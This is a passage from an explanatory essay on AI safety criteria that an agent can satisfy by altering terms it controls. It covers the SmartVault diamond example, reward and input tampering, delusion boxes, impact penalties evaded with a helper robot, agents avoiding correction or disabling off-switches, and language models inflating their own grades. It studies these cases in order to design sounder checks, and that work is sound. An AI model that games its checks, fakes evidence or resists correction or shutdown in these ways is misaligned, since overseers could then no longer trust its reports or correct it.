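# Safety criteria stated in terms the agent itself controls

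## What a safety criterion is and which parts of it an agent can change

A safety criterion is a condition that an AI system must meet to count as safe, together with a method for checking it. Developers use such criteria to decide whether to deploy a system or keep it running. They can also build a criterion into the system as a test that every plan must pass before the system acts. The condition usually concerns the world, such as that nobody gets hurt or that nothing goes missing. The check has to rely on evidence, and with a capable AI agent (a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective), much of that evidence comes from the agent's own forecasts, internal states and answers to questions.

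*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The agent's beliefs and reports cannot make this claim true, but the wrong kind of supporting evidence can be a term the agent controls. Such a term is a part of a criterion whose value the agent, or the training that shapes it, can change without changing the fact it is meant to track.

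### The vault and the diamond

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery. The AI uses a learned predictor, which takes the camera's images so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the AI carries out those actions. People judge the predicted video, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for action sequences whose predicted video looks good.

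Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video alone. A sequence that ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal, or with a tampered camera, can produce the same video as one that keeps the diamond safe.

The predictor is a world model, the part of an agent that represents its environment and predicts what will happen. Christiano and his co-authors picture it as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. Some variables are camera images and actions. The others, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a certain wire, are latent variables, which the model uses to explain what it observes but does not observe directly.

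A belief state is the agent's current internal summary of what it has seen, from which it predicts and plans. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition. Write O for observations, A for actions, π for the agent's rule for choosing actions and B<sub>t</sub> for the belief state at time t. Then B<sub>t</sub> is an adequate summary when

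P(future O | past O, past A, π) = P(future O | B<sub>t</sub>, π).

Once the agent has its belief state B<sub>t</sub>, the full history adds nothing to its predictions. A belief state can be a list of probabilities over possible situations, or the internal state of a neural network, which is a long list of unlabeled numbers.

The owner and the predictor may describe the same room very differently. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a world model uses to describe the world. The owner's ontology might contain one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might contain a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies that point. Translating the predictor's description into the owner's requires a mapping, a function that assigns human concepts to the agent's internal states. The mapping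 is easy to write in this case, because it only has to find the diamond among the points and look up which of the owner's options covers those coordinates. Other cases may be harder. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the 2021 report, describes learning such a mapping as the core difficulty of the whole problem. Christiano and his co-authors worry most about a messy mismatch, where the model's internal quantities do not correspond to anything a person would recognize as a concept.

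Reference is the relation between a term and the thing in the world it stands for. When the owner asks about "the diamond", the word refers to a particular stone. A latent variable that tracks "the camera shows a diamond" would match the owner's word in every ordinary situation but refer to something else. One of the report's informal signs that a model knows about a real thing is that a feature of its computation correlates robustly with the thing and, because of that correlation, helps the model do well at its task.

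### The criterion in symbols

Let w be the state of the world and m the internal state of the agent, including both its world model and its current belief state. Let φ be the mapping from internal states to human concepts, and let g be a test on those concepts that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A criterion checked inside the agent then has the form

g(φ(m)) = 1.

The intended condition depends on the state of the world, w. For the vault, let S(w) = 1 exactly when the real diamond is in the vault. The designer needs S(w) = 1 whenever g(φ(m)) = 1, for every combination of w, m and φ that could arise in use. But w does not appear in the criterion. It affects the result only through m, to the extent that the agent's observations and learning keep m accurate, and only if φ reads m correctly. To show that the criterion is unsound, it is enough to fix w at a state where the diamond is gone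 and find a reachable m or φ for which the test still passes.

Two numbers are enough to illustrate a change to m. Everitt and his co-authors point out that one world model may encode 90% confidence in situation 1 over situation 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another encodes the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose situation 1 is "the diamond is gone" and situation 2 is "the diamond is in the vault". Let φ take the second number as the probability that the diamond is in the vault, and let g require at least 0.8. Under the original encoding, φ returns 0.1 and the test fails, as it should. If the encoding flips, φ returns 0.9 and the test passes, even though the diamond is still gone and the agent is still 90% confident that it is gone.

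Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave language models a secret bit and asked them to report it truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. The mapping φ was a linear probe, a simple classifier that guesses the bit from the model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input). Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally conversations under a particular system prompt and took another, unchanged, from a reference prompt. Both identified the bit perfectly in new ally conversations. On the same set of rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model and its activations were identical in both cases, so the whole difference came from φ. The game is tiny and the prompt states the bit outright, which limits how far the results carry over to real monitoring, but the experiment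 does show that a mapping can pass every check in familiar conditions and be almost exactly backwards elsewhere.

In some proposals the agent estimates both of the quantities that the criterion compares. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews criteria that require an AI to change the world as little as possible. One of these compares the values of billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or a stock exchange's closing price, with the values they would have had if the AI had done nothing. Nobody could measure so many features, so the agent estimates both sets of values. Naiff and Goel note that the scheme assumes the agent does not tamper with its own world model.

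### Three versions of the vault criterion

A designer could write the criterion "the diamond is safe" in at least three ways, as a check on the camera image, the agent's belief, or the agent's statement. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* divides an agent and its surroundings into environmental states, observations, internal states and actions. In these terms, the camera image is an observation, the belief is an internal state, and the statement is an action. Whether the diamond is safe is a fact about the environmental state, which none of the three criteria checks directly.

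| Version | What the check reads | What can change while the diamond stays missing |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | An observation, or a prediction of one | The object in front of the lens; the camera; the predictor's accuracy |
| Belief | An internal state, through φ | How the world model forms and encodes beliefs; the choice of φ |
| Statement | An output in words | All that affects the belief version, and how the agent turns beliefs into answers |

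Designers move the criterion from camera data to something inside the agent because cameras are easy to fool. *Environmental goals*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an agent tasked with putting an apricot on a plate and a person who presses a reward button on seeing one there. The agent could make a fake apricot, seize the button, alter the link between the button and the reward signal, or take over the signal directly. The entry suggests aiming the agent at the apricot, a latent cause of its sense data, instead of at the data.

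Adding sensors helps up to a point. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) represents the vault in short computer programs with three measurements. Two record the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and the third checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the program meant to protect the vault rewrites the shine and description measurements, so all three come out positive. Christiano and his co-authors favor independent sensors as a precaution but would not rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat them all, and because an owner who keeps adding cameras to guard against the vault's own AI is in an arms race with it.

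The case for reading a predictor's beliefs rests on its accuracy. If it correctly forecasts an image of a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the tampering has to show up somewhere in its latent variables, so m already contains the information that the camera lacks. This is a good argument when predicting the image requires working out the theft. But as Everitt and colleagues note, a belief state contains no more information than the history it summarizes, and a model that learns only to predict observations needs to represent a fact only if some possible future observation would reveal it. So m might not represent a theft that could never leave a trace on any sensor.

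Reading beliefs also requires someone to find φ, and asking the agent is much easier. In the statement version, φ is replaced by a reporter, a component trained to answer questions about what a model knows using the model's internal states. The mapping is then also a product of training, and the reporter may learn to give the answer a human viewer would reach instead of what the model represents. Statements can also differ from the internal states of the model that makes them. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refuses to admit it knows the user's gender, while its activations carry strong signals for "female". This is a reason to prefer beliefs to statements, provided the beliefs can be read reliably.

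### How a term changes while the world does not

The agent may plan the change. If it can foresee how its actions will affect m or φ, it can choose actions for that effect, much as an agent in a "delusion box" arranges its own inputs. Naiff and Goel argue that an agent under a low-impact rule has an incentive to alter its world model until its actions look harmless. They consider this incentive stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because control over one's world model is also useful for goals in the real world. However, an agent that spoils its world model plans badly. That should discourage it from corrupting the whole model, but it is less of a deterrent to re-encoding the single variable that φ reads.

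Design can remove some of this incentive. Everitt and his co-authors show that an agent has no reason to influence later versions of its world model if it evaluates all future plans with its current one, the reward function stays fixed, and the world model affects the environment only through the agent's actions. Their result still depends on φ. If the reward function scores some belief states incorrectly, the agent may be able to get a high reward by entering them.

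Training can produce the same outcome without any plan. Suppose a developer penalizes an agent during training whenever g(φ(m)) = 0. Training adjusts the agent's parameters in whatever way reduces the penalty, and the penalty falls equally whether the agent learns to protect the diamond or the variable that φ reads shifts. Developers can apply this pressure by accident. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) records at least two incidents in which the AI company Anthropic unintentionally trained against its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The incidents affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic said it was uncertain how far the Mythos Preview incident had changed that model's reasoning. The same uncertainty applies to any criterion that reads the chain of thought.

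Search over plans has a related effect, although it exploits existing errors in m instead of creating new ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the world model predicts too optimistically, even without an attacker. Suppose the SmartVault considers 10,000 unsafe plans and its predictor wrongly passes one in a thousand. Ten unsafe plans get through, and if faking the diamond takes less effort than defending it, a search for the passing plan that takes the least effort will settle on one of them.

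Finally, the model can drift. As it keeps learning for reasons unrelated to the criterion, its internal states can stop meaning what φ takes them to mean. Jayabahu cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes' average score outside their original domain fell to 0.376, below chance, after training that never targeted the probes. The model's concepts can also change, not just the way it encodes them. Naiff and Goel give the human example of a person who loses their religious faith and comes to see private blasphemy as trivial rather than very high-impact.

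Of these routes, only planning requires intent. Showing that an agent has no wish to cheat is difficult, and it would address planning but not selection or drift.

An outside check would need ground truth, meaning correct answers about w that someone knows independently of the system under test. These answers need to cover cases where rival readings of m disagree. In Jayabahu's game, a truth probe fitted only on ally conversations scored about 0.006 against rivals for one reward-trained model, while a probe fitted on both kinds scored 1.000, though it also had more data. The check would also need a mapping that the agent and its training cannot adjust, and someone would have to repeat the check whenever m changes. Researchers can get ground truth by building model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw or secret, but the test is only as hard as the organism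 makes it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that researchers had tested existing elicitation techniques on models that nobody had built to resist them.

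## Finding out what sets each term of a criterion

A designer can look for terms the agent controls before anyone builds the system. The designer first lists every term in the criterion, along with the fact each one should track, and then draws a diagram of what determines each term's value, with an arrow from every cause to its effect. For each term, the designer crosses out the fact and checks whether a chain of arrows still leads from the agent's actions to the term. If one does, the agent may be able to change the term without changing the fact.

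For a vault criterion that reads the agent's belief, the drawing might contain these chains:

- action → diamond → camera image → belief → verdict
- action → camera image → belief → verdict
- action → world model → belief → verdict
- action → mapping → verdict

Only the top chain runs through the diamond. The chain that starts at the camera image covers fakes and tampered lenses. The drawing should include an arrow from action to world model if the agent can edit its own code or choose the data it learns from, and an arrow from action to mapping if developers refit the mapping on data the agent has influenced. A designer who can rule out those conditions may omit the arrows.

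The choice of nodes also matters. Everitt and colleagues point out in their work on reward tampering that a camera still shows what is in front of it, even if that is a picture. If the diagram has a single node for "the state of the room", the picture is part of that state, so the chain from action to image seems to pass through the fact about the diamond. The diamond needs its own node for the diagram to show that the chain can bypass that fact.

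### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turns drawings of this kind into a formal tool, the causal influence diagram. It is a network of arrows without loops, whose nodes are the decisions an agent makes, the utilities it tries to maximize, and all other variables. An arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. Every other arrow marks a possible causal influence.

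The diagrams help to find instrumental control incentives. An agent has such an incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means of getting more utility. Let U be the total utility, pa the information the agent has when it decides, and d an alternative decision. Write U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> for the utility that would result if d affected X, and through X whatever lies downstream, while everything else stayed as it was. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

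E[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

An agent has an incentive to control X if its decision would matter even if it could affect the utility only through X. Everitt and his co-authors prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. The designer can check for such a path by looking at the diagram, without knowing any probabilities.

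Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The system may therefore gain by changing the user, for instance with posts that stir up strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict. The proposed redesign rewards the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the utility, but the system still has a reason to offer posts the user would like. This works only if the click model accurately describes the original user. If it learned from people whom earlier posts had already changed, the utility will again depend on the effects of manipulation.

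A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. The actual dependence may be too weak to matter or may give the agent nothing it wants. A missing path is much better evidence, because it rules out the incentive however capable the agent becomes, as long as the diagram is correct. Drawing it correctly is hard because the designer has to know the causal relationships, and relationships that change over time are difficult to represent. The diagrams also do not show which of two incentives is stronger. An agent with no incentive to influence a sensor may still break it by accident, because the definition of an incentive does not cover side effects.

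*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that researchers have used models of this family to study reward tampering and to define honesty, deception and manipulation in AI systems. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive also applies to intention. If the graph has no path from a decision to an outcome, the agent cannot cause that outcome, intentionally or otherwise.

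The same tool can cover changes that come from training. Everitt and colleagues note that a diagram with a single decision can model supervised learning. A designer can therefore draw the vault criterion again, with the update to the network's parameters as the decision and the training objective as the utility. If the objective includes the verdict, a path runs from the update through the world model to the verdict without passing through the diamond.

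### Four agents and a delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) covers the chain that runs through an agent's own inputs. Each of its idealized agents weighs all the computable environments that fit its history and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which no real computer could calculate. A delusion box sits between the agent and the world. The box is any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Every action includes a program for the box and an act in the world. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider which agents would reprogram the box once they learn that it probably exists.

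A reinforcement-learning agent takes its utility from a reward number, between 0 and 1, that is part of each observation. It can program the box to show 1 forever. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and r̄ the reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent counts on full reward in every world that has no box. So the agent will use the box no later than when

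p > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is about 0.67 when r̄ = 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ = 0.9, so an agent with worse honest prospects needs less evidence before it switches.

A goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If three fake observations would satisfy the goal and reaching it in the world would take ten steps, the agent switches by the time p exceeds 2<sup>3−10</sup>, or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each correct prediction of its next observation, fills its view with a sequence it can predict. It needs fewer mistakes to discover the box than to learn the whole environment around it, so it can switch before it understands the rest of the world.

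The knowledge-seeking agent tries to eliminate as many candidate environments as it can. It can learn from a sequence it has programmed itself that it has a box, but nothing about the world behind the box. While the box is on, the total prior probability of the remaining candidates cannot fall below that of all environments that contain a box. The true environment is only one of these, and only real observations can eliminate any of the others. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently. They argue this for an optimal version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave in much the same way.

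In a causal influence diagram, all four agents have the same chain from action to box to observation to utility. The knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone because observations it makes up do not improve its score. A criterion can therefore remain effective despite a bypass if values the agent produces itself never count in the agent's favor, although this is hard to arrange for a criterion about diamonds.

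An agent that has taken over its inputs may remain active in the world. The reinforcement-learning agent has to overwrite only its reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. Under what they call reasonable circumstances, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent in these environments behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and it can lose only the program that collects that reward.

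### Utility defined over a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that agents will delude themselves if their utility depends only on their observations. Hibbard regards the knowledge-seeker as too specialized to be a general answer and proposes to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the variables inside the model. Let h be the history, q the most probable model given h, and z a possible sequence of the model's internal states. The utility is

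u(h) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | h, q) · u<sub>q</sub>(h, z).

Each possible course of hidden events contributes its utility, weighted by its probability under the model.

Hibbard's first example is a world of three true-or-false variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step one of them has a 1% chance of taking the opposite value. The agent sees two of the variables and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both readings with values of its own, but it doesn't, because its model records which readings it wrote, and invented readings carry no information about the hidden variable. If it stopped observing, its old readings would also go out of date, since each step brings another 1% chance of a break in the pattern. In a second example, an agent that keeps observing earns an average of 0.875 per step, while one that overwrites its observations earns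 0.5.

This improves on a criterion based on the camera's reading. The agent's actions still affect its observations, and its observations still affect its utility, but the agent gains nothing from a reading it knows it faked. This is why Hibbard insists that utility must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. Hibbard supports this with two examples but gives no proof for a broad class of agents. An exception is a deterministic world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything and so loses its reason to keep its sensors accurate.

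The larger gap is in u<sub>q</sub>. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function cannot name a variable in that model. It must instead contain a specification, and some procedure must then find the part of the model that fits. In the first example, the specification is roughly "the variable that neither reading shows". The match is easy because the toy world allows almost no alternative models. A program in Hibbard's appendix tries 1,458 candidate sets of simple rules, and only two reproduce the observed sequence, both of them the same set written differently. For agents in the physical world, Hibbard suggests specifications made of text, images or sounds, but acknowledges that the paper assumes the matching algorithms without discussing how they would work.

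That missing algorithm is the mapping φ. Hibbard considers the case where a specification matches nothing, and the agent either fails or keeps learning until something matches. A wrong match is more dangerous, because the agent carries on as if the match were correct. If the specification for "the diamond" were a set of photographs, it might match a latent variable for what the camera shows, and the agent would again have a reason to fake the image. Hibbard also expects the match to change in agents that keep learning. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not choose to rewrite its own utility function. That does not help here, because the text of the function can stay the same while the structure it matches changes.

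### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues examine this idea using a reward function that takes the agent's belief state as input. They distinguish reward function tampering, in which the agent changes the function that calculates its reward, from input tampering, in which it changes the information the function receives. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) uses the same division in its review of research on wireheading, the older name for an agent taking over its own reward signal. In most of the research it reviews, exploiting the reward signal is the best strategy under the reward the agent has, but the agent may or may not find the exploit.

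Belief-based rewards are a response to input tampering. Everitt and his co-authors illustrate them with a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. On certain squares it can stick pictures of diamonds over parts of its camera lens. An agent whose reward depends on the image covers its whole view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal. But if it tries to add a fifth picture, all of them fall off and its view clears. The diamonds' real positions can therefore affect what the agent sees later, so tracking them helps a model that learns to predict observations. A reward function that reads the model's beliefs about those positions can reward the agent for real diamonds.

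The reward function also has to keep working if the model's encoding of beliefs changes. If a later model swaps the two numbers in a belief state, as in the vault example with (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), a function that gives the first number as reward encourages the opposite behavior. Everitt and colleagues call this reversal time-inconsistency, and note that either tampering or ordinary further training could cause it.

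How the agent responds depends on how it plans. Their Claim 8 concerns an agent that takes into account that its later self will act on a later model. Such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its current model, because its action today can influence tomorrow's model, and therefore tomorrow's action and the rewards it cares about today. It has no reason to corrupt the model, but it may resist developers who want to improve it. It could also accept a new model as long as the reward function changed to match.

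Claim 9 is the formal version of the earlier result that an agent has no reason to influence later models if it evaluates all its plans with its current one. The agent's diagram has no path from an action through a future model to a reward. Both claims require a fixed reward function and a private model, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's actions.

The privacy condition is harder to meet for a safety criterion than for a reward. If inspectors read the agent's beliefs and shut it down over what they find, the beliefs affect the world through the inspectors. The diagram then needs an arrow from the world model to the environment, and Claim 9 no longer applies. A check that runs inside the agent and only filters its plans does not add this arrow.

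Even where Claim 9 holds, the reward function has to interpret the belief states correctly. The claim makes this easier because the agent leaves its model alone, which keeps the relation between the world and the belief states stable and makes an accurate interpretation possible in principle. Somebody still has to find that interpretation, and if retraining changed how the belief states encode the world, an agent of the Claim 9 type would do nothing to compensate.

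Everitt and his co-authors also suggest rewarding the agent only when it is clear that it has finished the task, which gives it a reason to produce evidence. For a safety criterion, this means treating "unknown" as a fail. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't protect against a belief state that φ wrongly classifies as certain.

A designer could avoid φ by judging the raw history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function of this kind exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the function can be defined to reward the agent only as long as it follows that policy. But anyone able to write such a function could usually have programmed the policy directly. A useful function would recognize success however the agent achieved it, which is difficult when the agent can influence how its observations relate to the facts.

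### Impact penalties and the agent that limits itself

A term can also depend on what the agent could do in the future. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) want an agent to avoid harmful side effects that nobody has listed. They observe that an action with large effects tends to change how well the agent could pursue many goals. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent auxiliary reward functions R<sub>1</sub>, …, R<sub>n</sub> in addition to its main reward R, and penalizes it for changing its ability to earn the auxiliary rewards.

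Let Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) be the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could expect from R<sub>i</sub> if it took action a in state s and then pursued R<sub>i</sub> as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

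The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the agent could earn 4 and 6 from two auxiliary rewards after doing nothing, but 2 and 7 after some action. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 and the scale is 10. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off could earn very little by waiting and much more by hiding, so hiding counts as a large gain. Turner and his co-authors tested the method in small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The agents could complete their tasks without the side effects, even though nothing in the rewards described those effects. As few as five random rewards were enough. So the penalty does track side effects, at least in these worlds.

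The version that learned without a model of its environment failed a test with an off-switch because it compared each action with only one step of inaction. Suppose the single auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.996. Disabling the switch early then incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable it on the next. Comparing it with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. Looking several steps ahead is one way to correct this.

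The method is meant to limit how much the agent changes what can happen in the world. But Q<sub>i</sub> measures what this agent could achieve, which depends partly on restrictions the agent can place on itself. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent could exploit the difference. In its example, an agent in a grid gets its main reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The auxiliary reward is for any robot reaching a red button. The agent can build a second robot from three parts lying beside it.

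The agent assembles the helper without legs. Throughout the assembly, the agent's best way to earn the auxiliary reward is still to walk to the red button itself, so Q does not change and the penalty is zero. The agent programs the helper to stand still for two turns and then do whatever serves the main reward. Then it attaches the legs. This does not change Q either, because the helper cannot help or hinder the agent during its two idle turns. From then on the agent does nothing, so the formula compares Q(s, ∅) with itself and the penalty stays at zero while the helper acts without restriction.

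Part of the gap closes if the penalty compares the present with a world where the agent had never acted. The helper then must not press the red button, because that would change what the agent could earn. It can still walk right past the button, whereas the agent would be penalized for coming within reach of it. The penalty therefore stops the helper from using a power but not from having it. For this to work, the agent must also give up some control over the helper, since an obedient helper would count as part of the agent's own power.

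The agent may not need a helper. Armstrong describes an agent that makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then walk straight past the red button, because it could not have turned toward it. In general, the penalty depends on the agent's possible future actions, so the agent can lower the penalty by ruling some of those actions out.

These are toy worlds with one auxiliary reward, and a larger set of rewards would put many more constraints on the helper. Armstrong accepts this but replies that a more capable agent has more ways to satisfy the constraints, and that it only has to reduce the penalty. Penalties for losing power work better against helpers than penalties for gaining it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the agent's own attainable utilities with scores from separate overseers.

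### Signs that a term has come loose

The clearest sign that the agent sets a term itself is a score that rises while an independent measure of the same fact does not. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) reports this result in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model did a task and then graded its own answer from 0 to 1. In one condition the grade was the reward. In another the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external score, so the two conditions differed only in whether the grade determined the reward.

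When Llama graded its own one-sentence news summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In a control condition with external scoring and no self-grades, both were about 0.20. The average gap between grade and accuracy on this task reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward, and was still about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on it. More than half of the gap would therefore have been there without any incentive, as overconfidence. To measure how much the incentive contributes, a designer has to compare the system with and without the link from grade to reward, as Africa and Ting did.

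The inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. This suggests looking first at terms whose correct value is hard to establish. Good performance on the task doesn't rule out inflation, since Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic despite an accuracy of 0.75. Removing the arrow to the reward may also leave other arrows in place. Africa and Ting warn that a more aware model might inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it. Safety criteria are especially exposed to this because their results often determine whether a model is deployed. The experiment covers only two small models and a very simple form of cheating.

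Other checks do not require knowing the right answer. A developer can run the same recorded observations through the world model before and after an update. If the verdict changes, the new model may be more accurate, or its encoding may no longer match the mapping, and someone has to find out which. The developer can also work out what value the term would take if the agent did nothing while the worst outcome happened. For Turner's penalty that value is zero, which would have pointed toward Armstrong's helper.

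An agent that gives up information or abilities for no reason related to its task is also worth examining. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker blinds itself, and Armstrong's walker gives up turning. Finally, the designer can compare the easiest way to satisfy the term with the easiest way to bring about the fact. The goal-seeking agent needed so little evidence for the box because faking success took three steps and achieving it took ten.

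### Two repairs and what they cost

Except for rewards based on the full history, every solution that Everitt and colleagues examine keeps a sensitive variable off the path from action to reward. The agent evaluates the future with the current version of the variable, the designer uses a latent variable that the agent cannot influence, or both.

Another grid of rocks and diamonds shows the effect of using the current reward function. The function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. A user in the grid will correct it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the function's settings by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collects both. An agent that judges all future outcomes by its current reward function would gain nothing from such a change.

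The drawback is time-inconsistency. The agent may spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then push them out again after a correction. If it anticipates corrections, it has a reason to prevent them, and in this grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. It accepts the correction and gathers diamonds if it plans as though no correction were coming, but then it cannot prepare for corrections and is optimizing for a future that will not happen, which may restrict how developers can train it. For the vault, the repair would mean judging every plan with a copy of the world model and mapping that developers have checked. The copy would gradually go out of date, and developers would have to check each replacement.

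With a latent variable, the agent treats what the user really wants as a hidden fact that it can learn about but not alter. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's information is trustworthy. It is difficult to specify how the evidence depends on the hidden fact. The agent never observes that fact, so it cannot learn the relationship from data, and the designer has to supply it. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The calculations can also require a lot of computing power. The agent still has an incentive to gather more information, which becomes a problem if it does so by, for example, forcibly interrogating the user.

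A variant uses the reward function that would have been in place if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The designer then does not have to specify how evidence relates to the user's wishes, as long as the agent can learn how corrections come about. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the harmless policy. Everitt and his co-authors suggest combining the two repairs, so that the agent learns about a latent variable but judges its plans by the current learning process. It would then have no reason to stop the user from changing that process if it went wrong.

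In the vault, the latent variable would be the diamond's location. The designer would have to specify how camera images relate to that location, including images the agent has faked. Both repairs also require someone to identify which part of the agent's model represents the diamond, and if that mapping can be chosen freely enough, almost any model can appear to pass.

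## Testing whether the choice of mapping alone can satisfy a criterion

A designer can also test the mapping φ directly by holding the world and the agent's conduct fixed, varying only φ, and checking whether some choice of φ makes the criterion true. For example, a model might have three states, a, b and c, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the criterion might require the state called "safe" to have a probability of at least 0.5. The criterion fails if "safe" names state a, as it should, but passes if someone attaches the name to b instead, even though the agent's beliefs and conduct have not changed.

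The problem gets worse if a name can cover several states. Three states then allow eight groupings, and five of them reach 0.5. Two of those five, {b} and {a, c}, are exact opposites, so defining "safe" as either one would satisfy the criterion.

Fixing some labels from outside leaves fewer mappings to choose from. With n states and k fixed labels, (n − k)! one-to-one mappings remain. Five states therefore allow 120 mappings with no labels fixed, 24 with one, 6 with two, and 2 with three. Which labels are fixed also matters, because the last two mappings can still give opposite verdicts if the open labels are "safe" and "stolen".

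Labeled examples are not enough to determine the mapping for a neural network, so the designer also has to restrict the mapping's form. Twenty neurons that are each on or off have 1,048,576 possible patterns, and a thousand labeled examples leave more than a million of them unlabeled.

To run the test on a real system, the designer can record the agent's activations during an episode in which the diamond is known to be gone, then search the permitted mappings for one that agrees with every fixed label and still returns "safe" for that episode. Finding such a mapping shows that the criterion is unsound, but failing to find one is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

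A developer can choose a bad mapping without intending to. If each of 120 mappings had an independent 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 70%. A developer should therefore commit to a mapping before seeing which ones give a good result.

### Newman's objection and Putnam's permutations

A longer criterion could also require that "safe" states usually lead to other "safe" states. This narrows the choice of mapping if "lead to" has a fixed meaning, but it may not if the mapping also determines what "lead to" means. Two arguments from philosophy show what happens when the mapping determines the meaning of every term.

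In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that people can infer the structure of the external world from the structure of their experience, even if they cannot know what the things in it are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that a claim about structure alone gives almost no information. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so if someone claims only that some relation with a certain pattern exists, anyone can produce one by pairing up objects until the pattern appears.

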